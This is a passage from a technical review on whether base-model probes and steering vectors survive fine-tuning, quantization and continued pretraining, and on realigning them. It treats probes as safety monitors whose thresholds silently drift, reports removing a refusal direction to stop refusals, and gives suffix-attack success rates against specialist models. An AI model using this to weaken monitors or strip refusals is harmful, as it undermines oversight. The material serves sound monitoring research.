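However, false positives alone can mislead. The probe might flag fewer harmless programming requests on Code Llama because the model distinguishes a process from a person more clearly, or because code training lowered the scores of all programming requests, including harmful ones such as a request to kill the antivirus process on someone else's computer. The programming set therefore also needs harmful requests with the same alarming words, so that the researcher can compute an AUC in each of the four cells.

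## Probes that stopped working and how to realign them

Frozen probes have failed after far less training than Code Llama received. The known cases involve LoRA fine-tuning, a tiny model trained on made-up stories, and successive releases of general-purpose models, where the probes' ranking of examples held but their classification thresholds no longer worked.

### Privacy probes failed most often

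Duan fitted probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Five were forms of *quantization*, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. The other seven were LoRA fine-tunes: three adapters trained on general, safety and privacy data, the same three merged into the weights, and one safety adapter trained on top of a quantized model (QLoRA). The tests covered four probes, six layers and five training samples, for a total of 2,520 comparisons.

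| Update | Median change in AUC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below an AUC of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | none |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

QLoRA has the worst result, but quantization may not be the cause. The result comes from a single adapter trained on safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data.

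Some probes failed much more often than others. Across all updates, probes that detect personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a probe that Duan calls "refusal-compliance". A third of these comparisons involved quantization, which did almost no damage. When those are excluded, the personal-information probes failed in over 80% of comparisons.

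Duan suggests that fine-tuning can easily displace personal information because it is a narrow feature in directions with little variance. Two of the seven fine-tunes also trained the models to rewrite text containing such information. But part of the contrast with the refusal-compliance probes comes from the AUC scale. The privacy probes started at a median AUC of 0.85 and the refusal-compliance probes at 0.99. If both lost a fifth of their class separation, the privacy probes' AUC would fall by 0.053 and count as a failure, while the refusal-compliance probes' would fall by only 0.018.

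The name "refusal-compliance" is also misleading. The probe's labels separate the safe prompts in XSTest from the unsafe ones, so it detects harmful requests, whether or not the model refuses them. Tsatsos used the same dataset and also found small losses, so the two studies agree more closely than Duan's overall failure rate suggests.

Shire and Kim found much smaller effects from LoRA. In their nine fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, the median change in AUC was about −0.009, and no probe lost as much as 0.05 when averaged over its training samples. They averaged activations over the whole prompt and chose the best layer, while Duan used the last token of a chat prompt at six fixed layers. Laubrock found that probes transfer worse at that token position. This may explain some of the difference, but the models and data also differ.

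### The probes that fell to chance

The most severe failure is in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), where probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training in all three runs. Dingeto does not name the model, but it was almost certainly a toy transformer with 8 layers and 256 coordinates, trained from scratch on 120,000 stories made by filling slots in a fixed template. This is likely because probes also failed completely between runs with different random seeds, as expected of models trained separately, while the paper's other trainable model, Pythia-160M, always started from the same published weights.

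The learning rate and data for the 1,500 steps are also unreported. Another set of runs on these stories used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for 3,000 steps. If the drift experiment was similar, the extra training was half as long as the original run, a larger proportion than Code Llama's quarter and far more than a typical LoRA fine-tune. A toy model's activations may also still be reorganising at that stage, whereas Llama 2 had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. Dingeto's probes also had to pick the right name, place or object from up to 20 options, which requires many directions to stay in place at once. A frozen probe can therefore fail completely under continued training, but this result is weak evidence of how soon that would happen in a 7B model.

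### Updates that break only the threshold

Most of the damage that Shire and Kim measured would not have met Duan's criteria. In their 18 main comparisons, AUC never dropped by as much as 0.05 or fell below 0.70, but the false-positive rate at the 1% threshold at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one.

The closest case tested to continued pretraining is the step from the base model Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B. The frozen probe's AUC went from 0.9163 to 0.9161. A probe would have been near chance on a model trained separately, so Llama 3.1 presumably continues from Llama 3's weights. CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer compared. Even so, the false-positive rate roughly tripled, and the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 42% to 57%. The release also changed how the model scales its position encoding, so the extra training may not be the only cause.

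Running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many exceed the old threshold catches most such failures. Across 156 combinations of model pair and layer, this check flagged 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 11% of the remaining cases. A rule based on AUC flagged only 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

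### Fitting a map between two models

When the ranking fails too, *realignment* can sometimes restore the probe without new labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled texts through both models, recording activations at the same layer and token position.
2. Fit a map from the adapted model's activations h′ to the base model's activations h.
3. Check the fit on texts held out from step 2.
4. Carry the old probe or steering vector through the map.

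An affine map predicts h as Mh′ + m. Least squares chooses the matrix M and the shift m that minimise the total squared error. Let the rows of H and H′ be the two models' activations, after subtracting their averages μ and μ′. Then

Mᵀ = (H′ᵀH′ + λI)⁻¹H′ᵀH and m = μ − Mμ′

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which has a unique solution only when there are more texts than coordinates, so Llama 2 7B needs over 4,096 texts. A positive λ gives *ridge regression*, which works with fewer texts but shrinks M towards zero.

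*Procrustes* alignment allows only rotations and reflections. It takes the singular value decomposition H′ᵀH = USVᵀ and sets M = VUᵀ.

The realigned probe's score is w·(Mh′ + m) + b, which is the same as using a new probe directly on h′ with

w′ = Mᵀw and b′ = b + w·m

A steering vector has to travel the other way, from the base model to the adapted one. If M is invertible, the new vector is

v′ = M⁻¹v

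The shift m cancels because a steering vector is a difference between activations. Probes and steering vectors transform the same way under a rotation, because Mᵀ and M⁻¹ are then equal. Under any other map, applying the probe's formula to a steering vector gives the wrong direction.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) faced the same asymmetry when they moved features between models of different sizes in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. A non-square matrix has no inverse, so they fitted a separate map in each direction and penalized each map for failing to undo the other. Probes transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model.

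#### A two-dimensional example

In the earlier toy model, w = (1, −1), b = −1 and the steering vector is v = (2, 0). Suppose that continued pretraining turns every activation (x, y) into (x + 1, x + y). The map back is

M = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]] and m = (−1, 1)

The realigned probe is therefore w′ = (2, −1) with b′ = −3, and the new steering vector is v′ = (2, 2). The last column of the table uses the best rotation for these four points, about 21°, instead of the affine map.

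| Statement | Base h | Adapted h′ | Frozen score | Affine score | Rotation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (4, 2) | (5, 6) | −2 | +1 | +1.0 |
| True, casual | (0, −2) | (1, −2) | +2 | +1 | +0.4 |
| False, formal | (2, 2) | (3, 4) | −2 | −1 | −0.4 |
| False, casual | (−2, −2) | (−1, −4) | +2 | −1 | −1.0 |

The frozen probe now responds only to wording, and its AUC is 0.5. The affine map restores the original scores exactly. The rotation cannot undo the stretching, but it still separates true statements from false ones. Adding v′ to the formal false statement moves it to (5, 6), the position of the formal true one. The old vector would move it to (5, 4), where there is no statement.

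### Why a better-fitting map can carry a probe worse

Duan tested realignment on 216 comparisons. Probes needed repair in 111 of them, and realignment repaired all 111 by a lenient standard, which required either recovering half of the lost AUC or getting back above 0.70. Typical results were much better. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC and returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the gain depended on matching the models. Duan doesn't say how the maps were fitted.

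In Dingeto's toy models, an affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, and recovering nearly all of it required a further, non-rotational change in 16 to 64 dimensions. These two recovery figures come from three pairs of models. Two of the pairs compared separately trained models, so only one involved a probe that had stopped working during training.

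In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) found that rotations transferred probes between models better than more flexible maps did. They used six chat models from four families, so most of the pairs were unrelated. With 600 unlabelled sentences, rotation gave a median AUC of 0.88 over four tasks. Five more flexible maps, including ridge regression and small neural networks, matched the activations more closely but scored 0.81 to 0.85. Using 20,000 sentences did not reverse the order.

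Least squares mainly reduces error in directions that vary a lot in the fitting text. A quarter of the directions held 97% of that variation, but about 40% of the weight of a probe for mathematics problems was in the other three quarters. Ridge regression shrank the lowest-variance quarter about seven times as much as the highest, which weakened parts of the probe that mattered, whereas a rotation doesn't shrink any direction.

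The fitting data could explain why these results differ. Dingeto had about 27 pairs of activations per coordinate, presumably from the kind of story the probes were built for. Alpman and Altun had at most eight pairs per coordinate, from text with little connection to most of their tasks.

Code Llama began with Llama 2's coordinates, so one could penalise the distance between M and the identity matrix, rather than the size of M as ridge regression does. Where the text gives little information about a direction, the old probe would then stay as it was instead of shrinking. Nobody seems to have tested this for adapted models, although Shire and Kim did something similar when they chose the rotation closest to the identity. After realignment, their old threshold missed its intended false-positive rate by a factor of more than 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases with that rotation, and in all 27 with ridge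 regression. AUC held up with both methods, but a realigned probe still needs a new threshold.

A good result can also come from fitting the map on the same texts that define the concept. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with steering vectors and ordinary least squares in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. Llama 2's own vector for "survival instinct" raised the probability of the matching answers from 33.86% to 60.00%, and vectors mapped from Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 raised it to 59.95% and 59.97%. This close agreement is expected because least squares can fit every text exactly when there are fewer texts than coordinates. A difference of means computed on those texts then reproduces the target model's own vector, which anyone with the labelled texts could compute directly. Huang and colleagues also report that a map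 fitted for one concept works for others, which is the more useful result.

### Which unlabelled text to use

Alpman and Altun compared three kinds of text for fitting the rotation: encyclopedic sentences, an equal mix of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text, and unlabelled text from each probe's own task. On the four main tasks, the mix did about as well as the encyclopedic sentences. On a separate test of detecting hidden malicious instructions, 600 mixed texts raised the AUC of difference-of-means probes from 0.78 to 0.89 and did better than 5,000 encyclopedic sentences. Text from the probe's own task added about 0.02 on the main tasks, mostly from TruthfulQA, where the fitting texts shared a template with the test.

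They didn't test specialist fields such as biomedicine, and their models were not domain-adapted, so the best choice of fitting text for Code Llama or BioMistral has to be inferred. If code training changed the activations for code more than those for ordinary prose, a map fitted only on prose would miss part of the change. Source files rarely vary in harmfulness or sentiment, so the directions for those concepts would have little influence on a map fitted only on code. A sensible starting point is therefore a mixture of general text and requests from the new field, in the format the probe will be used on, including some where the concept is likely to be present. Testing the map separately on held-out text of each kind would show whether it works for both.

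Even a perfect map reproduces the base model's activations, including its mistakes. If Code Llama has learned to separate "kill a process" from "kill a person" more clearly than Llama 2 does, mapping its activations back to Llama 2's could lose that improvement.

### Remedies in order of cost

| Remedy | Requirements | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Recentre the activations | Unlabelled text with the original balance of classes | A damaged ranking |
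| Set a new threshold | Harmless prompts like those in actual use | A damaged ranking |
| Fit a map | Both models and unlabelled text | A lost concept, or changes that one map cannot capture |
| Train on a few labels | Perhaps a few dozen labelled texts | A lost concept, or one too subtle for so few examples |
| Refit the probe fully | The whole labelled set | A lost concept, or labels that wording gives away |

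Recentring replaces the base model's average activation with the adapted model's. The result depends heavily on the balance of harmful and harmless prompts used to compute the new average. Shire and Kim updated both the average and the standard deviation of every coordinate. When they used the original training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. With 1,000 prompts, only 1% of them harmful, it was 5 to 24 times the target, and in eight of nine cases worse than with no repair. The old average lay midway between the two classes, so recentring on mostly harmless text moves harmless prompts up to that midpoint, closer to the threshold.

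Resetting a probe's threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought its false-positive rate to within 2% of the target in all nine cases that Shire and Kim tested, but it didn't restore detection. The probe caught 40% of harmful prompts on Mistral 7B and 35% on its chat version with the new threshold. Harmful prompts also need to be kept out of the stored set, because ten high-scoring ones among the thousand cut detection to below 2%.

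The prompts used to set a probe's threshold must also resemble those it will be used on. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false positives on harmless prompts from one dataset, and it flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. A probe trained directly on the target model flagged 27%, so the choice of prompts caused most of the increase. A monitor for Code Llama would need a threshold set on harmless programming requests.

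A new probe trained on a small number of labelled examples can quickly outperform one mapped from the old model. In Alpman and Altun's tests, a probe carried over by rotation did no better than a new probe trained on 4 labelled examples on XSTest, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on the mathematics task. Combining the carried probe with a few new labels met their standard for improvement on only one task of four. A carried probe should be more useful when the new model is a direct descendant of the old one, because the two share a starting point.

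A full refit recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 comparisons where Duan tried it. Refitting can fail only if the concept is no longer linearly readable, and Dingeto produced such a case in Pythia-160M. Training with extra classifiers had let probes detect from the model's activations whether certain common words had appeared recently, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Dingeto then removed the classifiers and continued pretraining on 131 million tokens of web text at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The AUC of freshly fitted probes fell to about 0.84 within 250 steps and 0.80 after 2,000.

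In a version of Pythia that never had the classifiers, the AUC for the same words stayed at about 0.78 throughout. This suggests that the model kept what it had learned to represent through ordinary pretraining and lost the part that only the extra classifiers had maintained. Llama 2's truth and harmfulness directions also come from ordinary pretraining, which is a weak reason to expect them to survive too. But keeping track of recent words still helped the model predict Dingeto's web text, and keeping track of harm may help Code Llama much less when it predicts code.

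## Steering an adapted model with the base model's vectors

Unlike probing, steering also depends on the later layers, which continued pretraining changes too. A vector from the base model can therefore still match the concept's direction in the adapted model but have no effect when used for steering, or have an effect it didn't have in the base model.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues found a base-model vector that has a new effect in a finetuned model. They studied *backtracking*, in which a reasoning model breaks off with "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran text written by DeepSeek's R1 through the base model Llama 3.1 8B and computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 10, using tokens shortly before each backtracking sentence. Adding this vector to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek trained from the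 same base model by distillation, caused it to backtrack, but adding it to Llama 3.1 8B itself did not.

A vector fitted on the reasoning model had a cosine above 0.7 with the base-derived vector and also induced backtracking only in the reasoning model. Neither result came from directly boosting the word "Wait", because the base-derived vector did not project onto such words at early and middle layers. The direction existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed the later layers so that they used it for backtracking. Code training could just as well weaken the later layers' response to a direction such as harmfulness.

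### Matching the strength and the layer

Llama-type models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward step. The effect of a steering vector therefore depends on its size relative to the activation. Suppose the vector has a norm of 5, and the activations have a norm of 50 in the base model and 75 in the adapted one. The vector's norm is then 10% of the activation's in the base model and 6.7% in the adapted one. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, adding it turns the activation by 5.7° in the base model and 3.8° in the adapted one. To restore the 10% ratio, the vector needs a norm of 7.5, so the steering coefficient α has to rise from 1 to 1.5.

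That correction is exact if training has scaled up all the activations by half, because the gap between true and false statements has also grown by half. But if the increase in norm comes from a few large coordinates unrelated to truth, the gap may still be 5, and a vector of norm 7.5 would push a false statement's activation past that of its true counterpart. The ratio of norms is therefore a sensible first guess at the steering strength, but it needs checking.

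Sadeghi and Becker set their steering strengths as a share of the activation norm, and still used shares ten times smaller for Gemma 3 than for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5. To compare directions fairly, they measured the side effect of each one on ordinary text:

K = average over neutral sentences of Σ p₀(t) log(p₀(t) / p₁(t))

where p₀(t) and p₁(t) are the probabilities of next token t without and with steering. They tried six strengths, recorded K and the intended effect at each, and compared the directions at the same K. Someone moving a vector from Llama 2 to Code Llama could do the same with three candidates: the old vector, one refitted on Code Llama, and a random one.

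The comparison with a random vector matters because steering in any direction can change an uncertain answer. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "I don't know", the fraction of uncertain wrong answers that became abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points. Random directions with the same K raised it by 1 to 9 points.

Increasing the steering strength to compensate for a weak vector is risky. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that strong steering can degrade the text, and that a vector that works well on average can have no effect or backfire on some inputs. The best layer also varies between models. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), a sweep over all layers selected layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for Qwen1.5 14B Chat. Within each model, the best layer was similar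 for many concepts, so one sweep on an adapted model might be enough for several of the base model's vectors.

### Vectors moved from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-Math

The closest test of steering transfer to a domain-adapted model uses vectors for solving mathematics problems. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski et al., 2025) froze all of a model's weights and trained only one added vector per layer. These vectors matched and sometimes beat full fine-tuning on two mathematics benchmarks. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky et al., 2026) then moved such vectors between related models.

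The vectors start at zero. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the vectors to make successful attempts more likely. For the transfer test, Sinii and colleagues inserted one model's complete set of vectors into another model of the same size, and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. They report the share of the possible gain:

share = (score with donor's vectors − score without vectors) / (score with own vectors − score without vectors)

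| Model steered | Source of vectors | No vectors (%) | Source's vectors (%) | Own vectors (%) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | base | 14.33 | 23.42 | 42.82 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | base | 11.33 | 19.48 | 34.11 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | base | 35.82 | 37.51 | 38.89 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | base | 13.44 | 23.22 | 23.82 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | Math | 12.04 | 30.00 | 36.44 | 0.74 |
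| Qwen2.5 1.5B base | Math | 0.52 | 7.57 | 22.72 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Math | 35.82 | 34.78 | 38.89 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | Math | 13.44 | 16.64 | 23.82 | 0.31 |

The base model's vectors gave the mathematical models about a third of the gain from their own vectors, and gave the instruction-tuned models a larger share. The raw scores only weakly support the conclusion that mathematical training disrupts steering more than instruction tuning does. At 7B, the instruction-tuned model gained 1.7 points from the base vectors and 3.1 from its own (a share of 0.55), while the mathematical model gained 9.1 and 28.5 (a share of 0.32). At 1.5B, the base vectors added similar amounts to the two models (8.2 points for Math and 9.8 for Instruct), and the shares differ mainly because the mathematical model gained more than twice as much from its own vectors.

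In the reverse direction, the mathematical vectors produced 0.74 of the possible gain in the 7B base model but only 0.32 in the 1.5B base model, so the results don't consistently show better transfer in either direction. The 7B base model's score without vectors had a reported spread of 5.85 points. Moving that score up or down by this amount changes the 0.74 to 0.65 or 0.79, respectively.

The figure of −0.34 makes the loss look larger than it is. The mathematical vectors lowered the 7B Instruct model's score by about one point, while its own vectors raised it by only three. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the six benchmarks. Most of the loss came from AMC23, a small benchmark of competition problems, where accuracy fell from 50.3% to 46.3%.

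#### What the transferred vectors may be doing

Unlike a difference of means for truth or sentiment, these vectors are trained with reinforcement learning, so they can encode anything that leads to more correct answers, including better formatting. Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math 7B and found that it mostly promoted "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt without steering raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, more than the 9.1 points gained from the whole set of base vectors.

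How the model picks tokens has a similarly large effect. The scores in the table come from sampling tokens according to their probabilities. When the same mathematical model always chose the most probable token, it scored 24.8% without vectors, slightly above its 23.42% with the base model's vectors. The transferred gain could therefore come largely from a better opening or less random output, but the transfer test cannot distinguish these from a real improvement in reasoning.

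*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that late-layer steering appeared to correct a reasoning failure but worked much like directly raising the probability of certain answer tokens. Accuracy on entailment rules that the model had already mastered fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. A test on Code Llama should therefore check related tasks that the vector is not supposed to change.

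The result is also hard to interpret because the vectors act at every layer. Qwen2.5-Math 7B has 28 layers, and the transfer test does not show which of the 28 vectors still worked. The choice of layer can matter a lot, because when vectors were trained for one layer at a time, the model scored 35.5% with a vector at layer 22, about 21% at layer 23 or 24, and 38.2% at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues trace the dip at layers 23 and 24 to the rescaling step at the start of layer 25.

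A vector for one layer may not suit another. Steering with an early layer's vector shifted a much later layer's activations in a direction nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that later layer, even though steering at either layer often raised accuracy by similar amounts.

The prompt's format can also determine whether steering helps. Vectors from the Llama 3.1 base model raised the Instruct version's score from 3.33% to 17.03% when the prompt had the format used to train the vectors. With the same models and vectors but another prompt format, the score went from 11.81% to 11.66%.

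Steering with the base model's vectors still had some useful effect on Qwen2.5-Math after more than a trillion tokens of mathematical training, though there is doubt about which checkpoint that training started from. This doesn't establish that a truth, sentiment or harmfulness vector would survive the same training.

### Truth vectors transfer well to instruction-tuned models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) steered adapted models with concept vectors from their base models, but the adaptation was instruction tuning rather than continued pretraining. They computed a truth direction by difference of means from simple statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and similar subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took the direction from layer 12 and applied it at layers 8 to 12. The model saw four labelled examples, then labelled a new statement TRUE or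 FALSE.

For a false statement, their measure of the effect is

effect = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

where P is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, before steering (P₀) and after (P₁). An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model is certain the false statement is true. They used a matching formula for true statements.

Across six datasets, steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the base model's vector had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the Instruct model's own vector. The effects differed by at most 0.04 on any dataset, and the base vector had the larger effect on five of the six. Results were similar for Mistral 7B, with differences of at most 0.02. Du and colleagues held out each dataset in turn when fitting the vectors, so the agreement does not depend on steering the same statements used to fit them.

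This is good evidence that truth steering can survive instruction tuning without any realignment. But the test is narrow, because the model only chooses between two words after four worked examples. The vector could change the TRUE/FALSE verdict without changing how truthful the model is when it writes an explanation, which is the kind of behaviour that Code Llama's lower TruthfulQA score concerns.

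### Refusal vectors transfer less well

Du and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' method to repeat the comparison for refusal. They added each vector to cause refusals and removed it to prevent them. The table shows the share of 100 requests that each model refused. The model labelled SFT is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on example responses but not on human preferences.

| Model steered | Test | No steering | Own vector | Base model's vector |
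|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | add, harmless requests | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | remove, harmful requests | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | add, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | remove, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | add, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | remove, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
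| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | add, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | remove, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |

The base vectors mostly failed to steer the adapted models, with two exceptions. One made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% in the base model. The other cut the small Qwen model's refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the effect of that model's own vector. Transfer to the Qwen model was more successful in this test than Du and colleagues suggest when they describe it as unsuccessful overall.

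Part of the failure in Llama may come from where they measured the base vector. They chose the best-performing position for each model, which was the fourth token from the end of the prompt in the base model and the last token in the Instruct model. The fourth-last token is probably part of the request itself, because they used a short prompt format for the base model. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness there and refusal at the end of the prompt, so the two vectors may represent different things. Token position cannot be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues used the last token for both versions of Gemma and still got poor transfer.

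The more basic reason is presumably that instruction tuning teaches refusal. The Llama 3.1 base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, far fewer than its descendants did. Training on code or medical papers doesn't target refusal in the same way, so a base model's weak refusal vector might work about as well in an adapted base model as in the original. For descendants of chat models, such as BioMistral, the question is whether the parent's refusal direction survives specialist training.

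### A chat model's refusal direction in medical, legal and financial models

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested this with specialist versions of Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B Instruct. They wanted to restore refusals that specialist training had weakened. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they edited the attention and feed-forward output weights at one layer so that

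h′ = h + α (r·Πh) r

where h is the original output of that part of the layer, r is the chat model's refusal direction, and Π keeps only the directions most active on harmful prompts. The edit amplifies whatever refusal signal is already present and adds nothing when that signal is zero. This makes it more selective than ordinary steering, but it is also a different test from adding an unchanged vector.

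The next table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the edit. The suffix attack appends a string of characters optimised to prevent refusal. The last column covers harmful requests from the model's own field, with no suffix added.

| Adapted model | Refusal layer, original → adapted | Suffix attack | Own-field requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, medical | 14 → 13 | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
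| Llama 2 Chat, law | 14 → 12 | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat, finance | 14 → 12 | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 31 → 21 | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 31 → 31 | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The old direction helped in every model. It helped least against the suffix attack in the law and finance versions of Llama 2 Chat, whose training was probably the most similar of the five to Code Llama's. Their developers appear to have continued pretraining them on specialist documents rewritten as reading-comprehension exercises, while the medical Llama was instruction-tuned. Chhabra and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each model, so comparisons between models are rough.

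In the medical Llama, the chat model's direction was also compared with one refitted on the adapted model, this time without the restriction Π. At layer 13, the chat model's direction reduced the success rate of the suffix attack from 31% to 4%, while the refitted one reduced it only to 25%. The chat model's direction was less effective at its original layer, 14, where it reduced the rate to 20%. Finding the better layer took labelled prompts from both classes, so reusing the direction saved less work than it might seem.

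The refitted direction's weakness may have more to do with the token position it was taken from than with its being newer. The selection procedure took it from the fifth token before the end of the prompt, but took the chat model's direction from the last token, where the model predicts the first word of its response. At that last token, the edit along the chat model's direction distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones much more sharply than the edit along the refitted direction did.

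The edit needed to be selective because a refusal vector strong enough to stop attacks can easily make a model refuse harmless requests too. When Chhabra and colleagues tested ordinary activation addition for comparison, the rate at which the five models refused harmless requests rose by 89 to 99 percentage points. With their own method, it changed by between −0.8 and 1.3 points.

### Whether probe transfer predicts steering transfer

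In their truth experiments, Du and colleagues used the base model's difference of means as a probe on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Its accuracy was between 2.3 points below and 3.8 points above that of the Instruct model's own probe. The same kind of direction, also taken from the base model, steered the Instruct model well.

In the medical Llama, harmful and harmless prompts were less separated than in the original chat model along all three directions that Chhabra and colleagues tested, including the old refusal direction. The layer's output along the old direction had also fallen by about a quarter, almost entirely because earlier layers supplied less of the signal. Yet amplifying that direction still produced refusals, so later layers can respond to a direction much as before even when the probe signal is weaker.

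Steering can also fail even when a concept remains easy to detect. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, used questions designed to provoke errors such as neglecting base rates. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, changing the steering coefficient α from +5 to −5 raised the share of biased answers from 31% to 69%. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same procedure moved the share by at most 5 percentage points, without a steady trend, across the four layers they tried. The bias was linearly decodable in both models.

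The distilled model was trained from the Llama base model, not the Instruct version, so this comparison is between two models derived from the same base. If Liu and Sreedhar refitted the direction on the distilled model, the failure comes from how that model responds to steering, and a better map between the models would not fix it. If they reused the old direction, rotation could be part of the cause. The fixed steering strengths might also have been too small for the distilled model's activations, in which case a calibrated vector might do better.

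Only Sadeghi and Becker compare probe transfer with steering transfer numerically, and they do so between unrelated model families. Their transferred probes all kept similar shares of above-chance AUC, but the share of the steering effect that survived varied widely, so probe scores do little to predict which vectors will work for steering.

AUC slightly overstates how well the probes transferred, because the original probes were nearly perfect. The transferred probes kept 65–79% of the original probes' class separation (d′). This was still a larger share than the steering vectors kept in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all six for truth. The maps may account for some of the difference, because they fitted the truth and sentiment texts less well than neutral text. By the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, 9 of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive.

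A frozen probe takes little compute and can serve as a first check, but it can't replace a steering test, especially when the probe and the steering vector are different directions.

### No test yet on Code Llama or a biomedical base model

No one seems to have published a test of moving a sentiment or harmfulness vector from Llama 2 to Code Llama, or from a general base model to a biomedical one. The closest work, by Chhabra and colleagues, uses a refusal direction and chat models.

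Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, used difference-of-means vectors to make three code models favour particular programming languages and libraries, often even when the prompt asked for a different one. They did not test whether vectors from general-purpose base models still worked in code models.

A researcher could compute a difference-of-means sentiment vector for Llama 2 7B and another for Code Llama 7B, then steer Code Llama's continuations of neutral openings with the Llama 2 vector, its own vector and a random vector, all at the same K. Steering Llama 2 with its own vector would show how strong the effect was before code training.

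If Code Llama's own sentiment vector steers it and the base model's vector doesn't, the useful direction has probably moved, and realigning the base model's vector may help. If neither vector steers the model at any layer or reasonable strength, but a refitted probe still detects sentiment, Code Llama's later layers probably no longer respond to that direction as the base model's did. In that case, realignment would not help.

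## Whether a rewarmed learning rate makes directions drift more

An old steering vector works only if the later layers still respond to it, and a high learning rate lets training change those layers more. Developers often raise the rate again, or rewarm it, when continued pretraining starts. In experiments on rewarming, higher rates made models forget more of their original text, as measured by prediction loss. Nobody seems to have varied the peak rate of continued pretraining and measured the effect on a probe, a steering vector or a concept's direction. In the closest test, which used instruction tuning, higher rates rotated the residual stream further.

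### How much further the weights can move

A model learns new material slowly at the low learning rate where its base run ends. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore raised the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ back to 3 × 10⁻⁴, then let it fall again along the usual half cosine. The average rate over this decay is 1.65 × 10⁻⁴, halfway between the peak and final rates, which is 5.5 times the rate of a run that stays at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Over the 132,366 steps of their English run, the rates add up to about 22 with rewarming and 4 without.

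As with Code Llama, these sums are rough upper limits on how far a weight can move. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) also uses the sum as an approximate measure of total movement. But the ratio of 5.5 doesn't predict how much further a rewarmed model ends up from its base. The ratio of distances would be about 6.4 if every step went in a random direction, because the largest steps would count for more, and 1 if both runs settled in the same place.

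Distance is also a poor guide to damage. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in loss on the original text as

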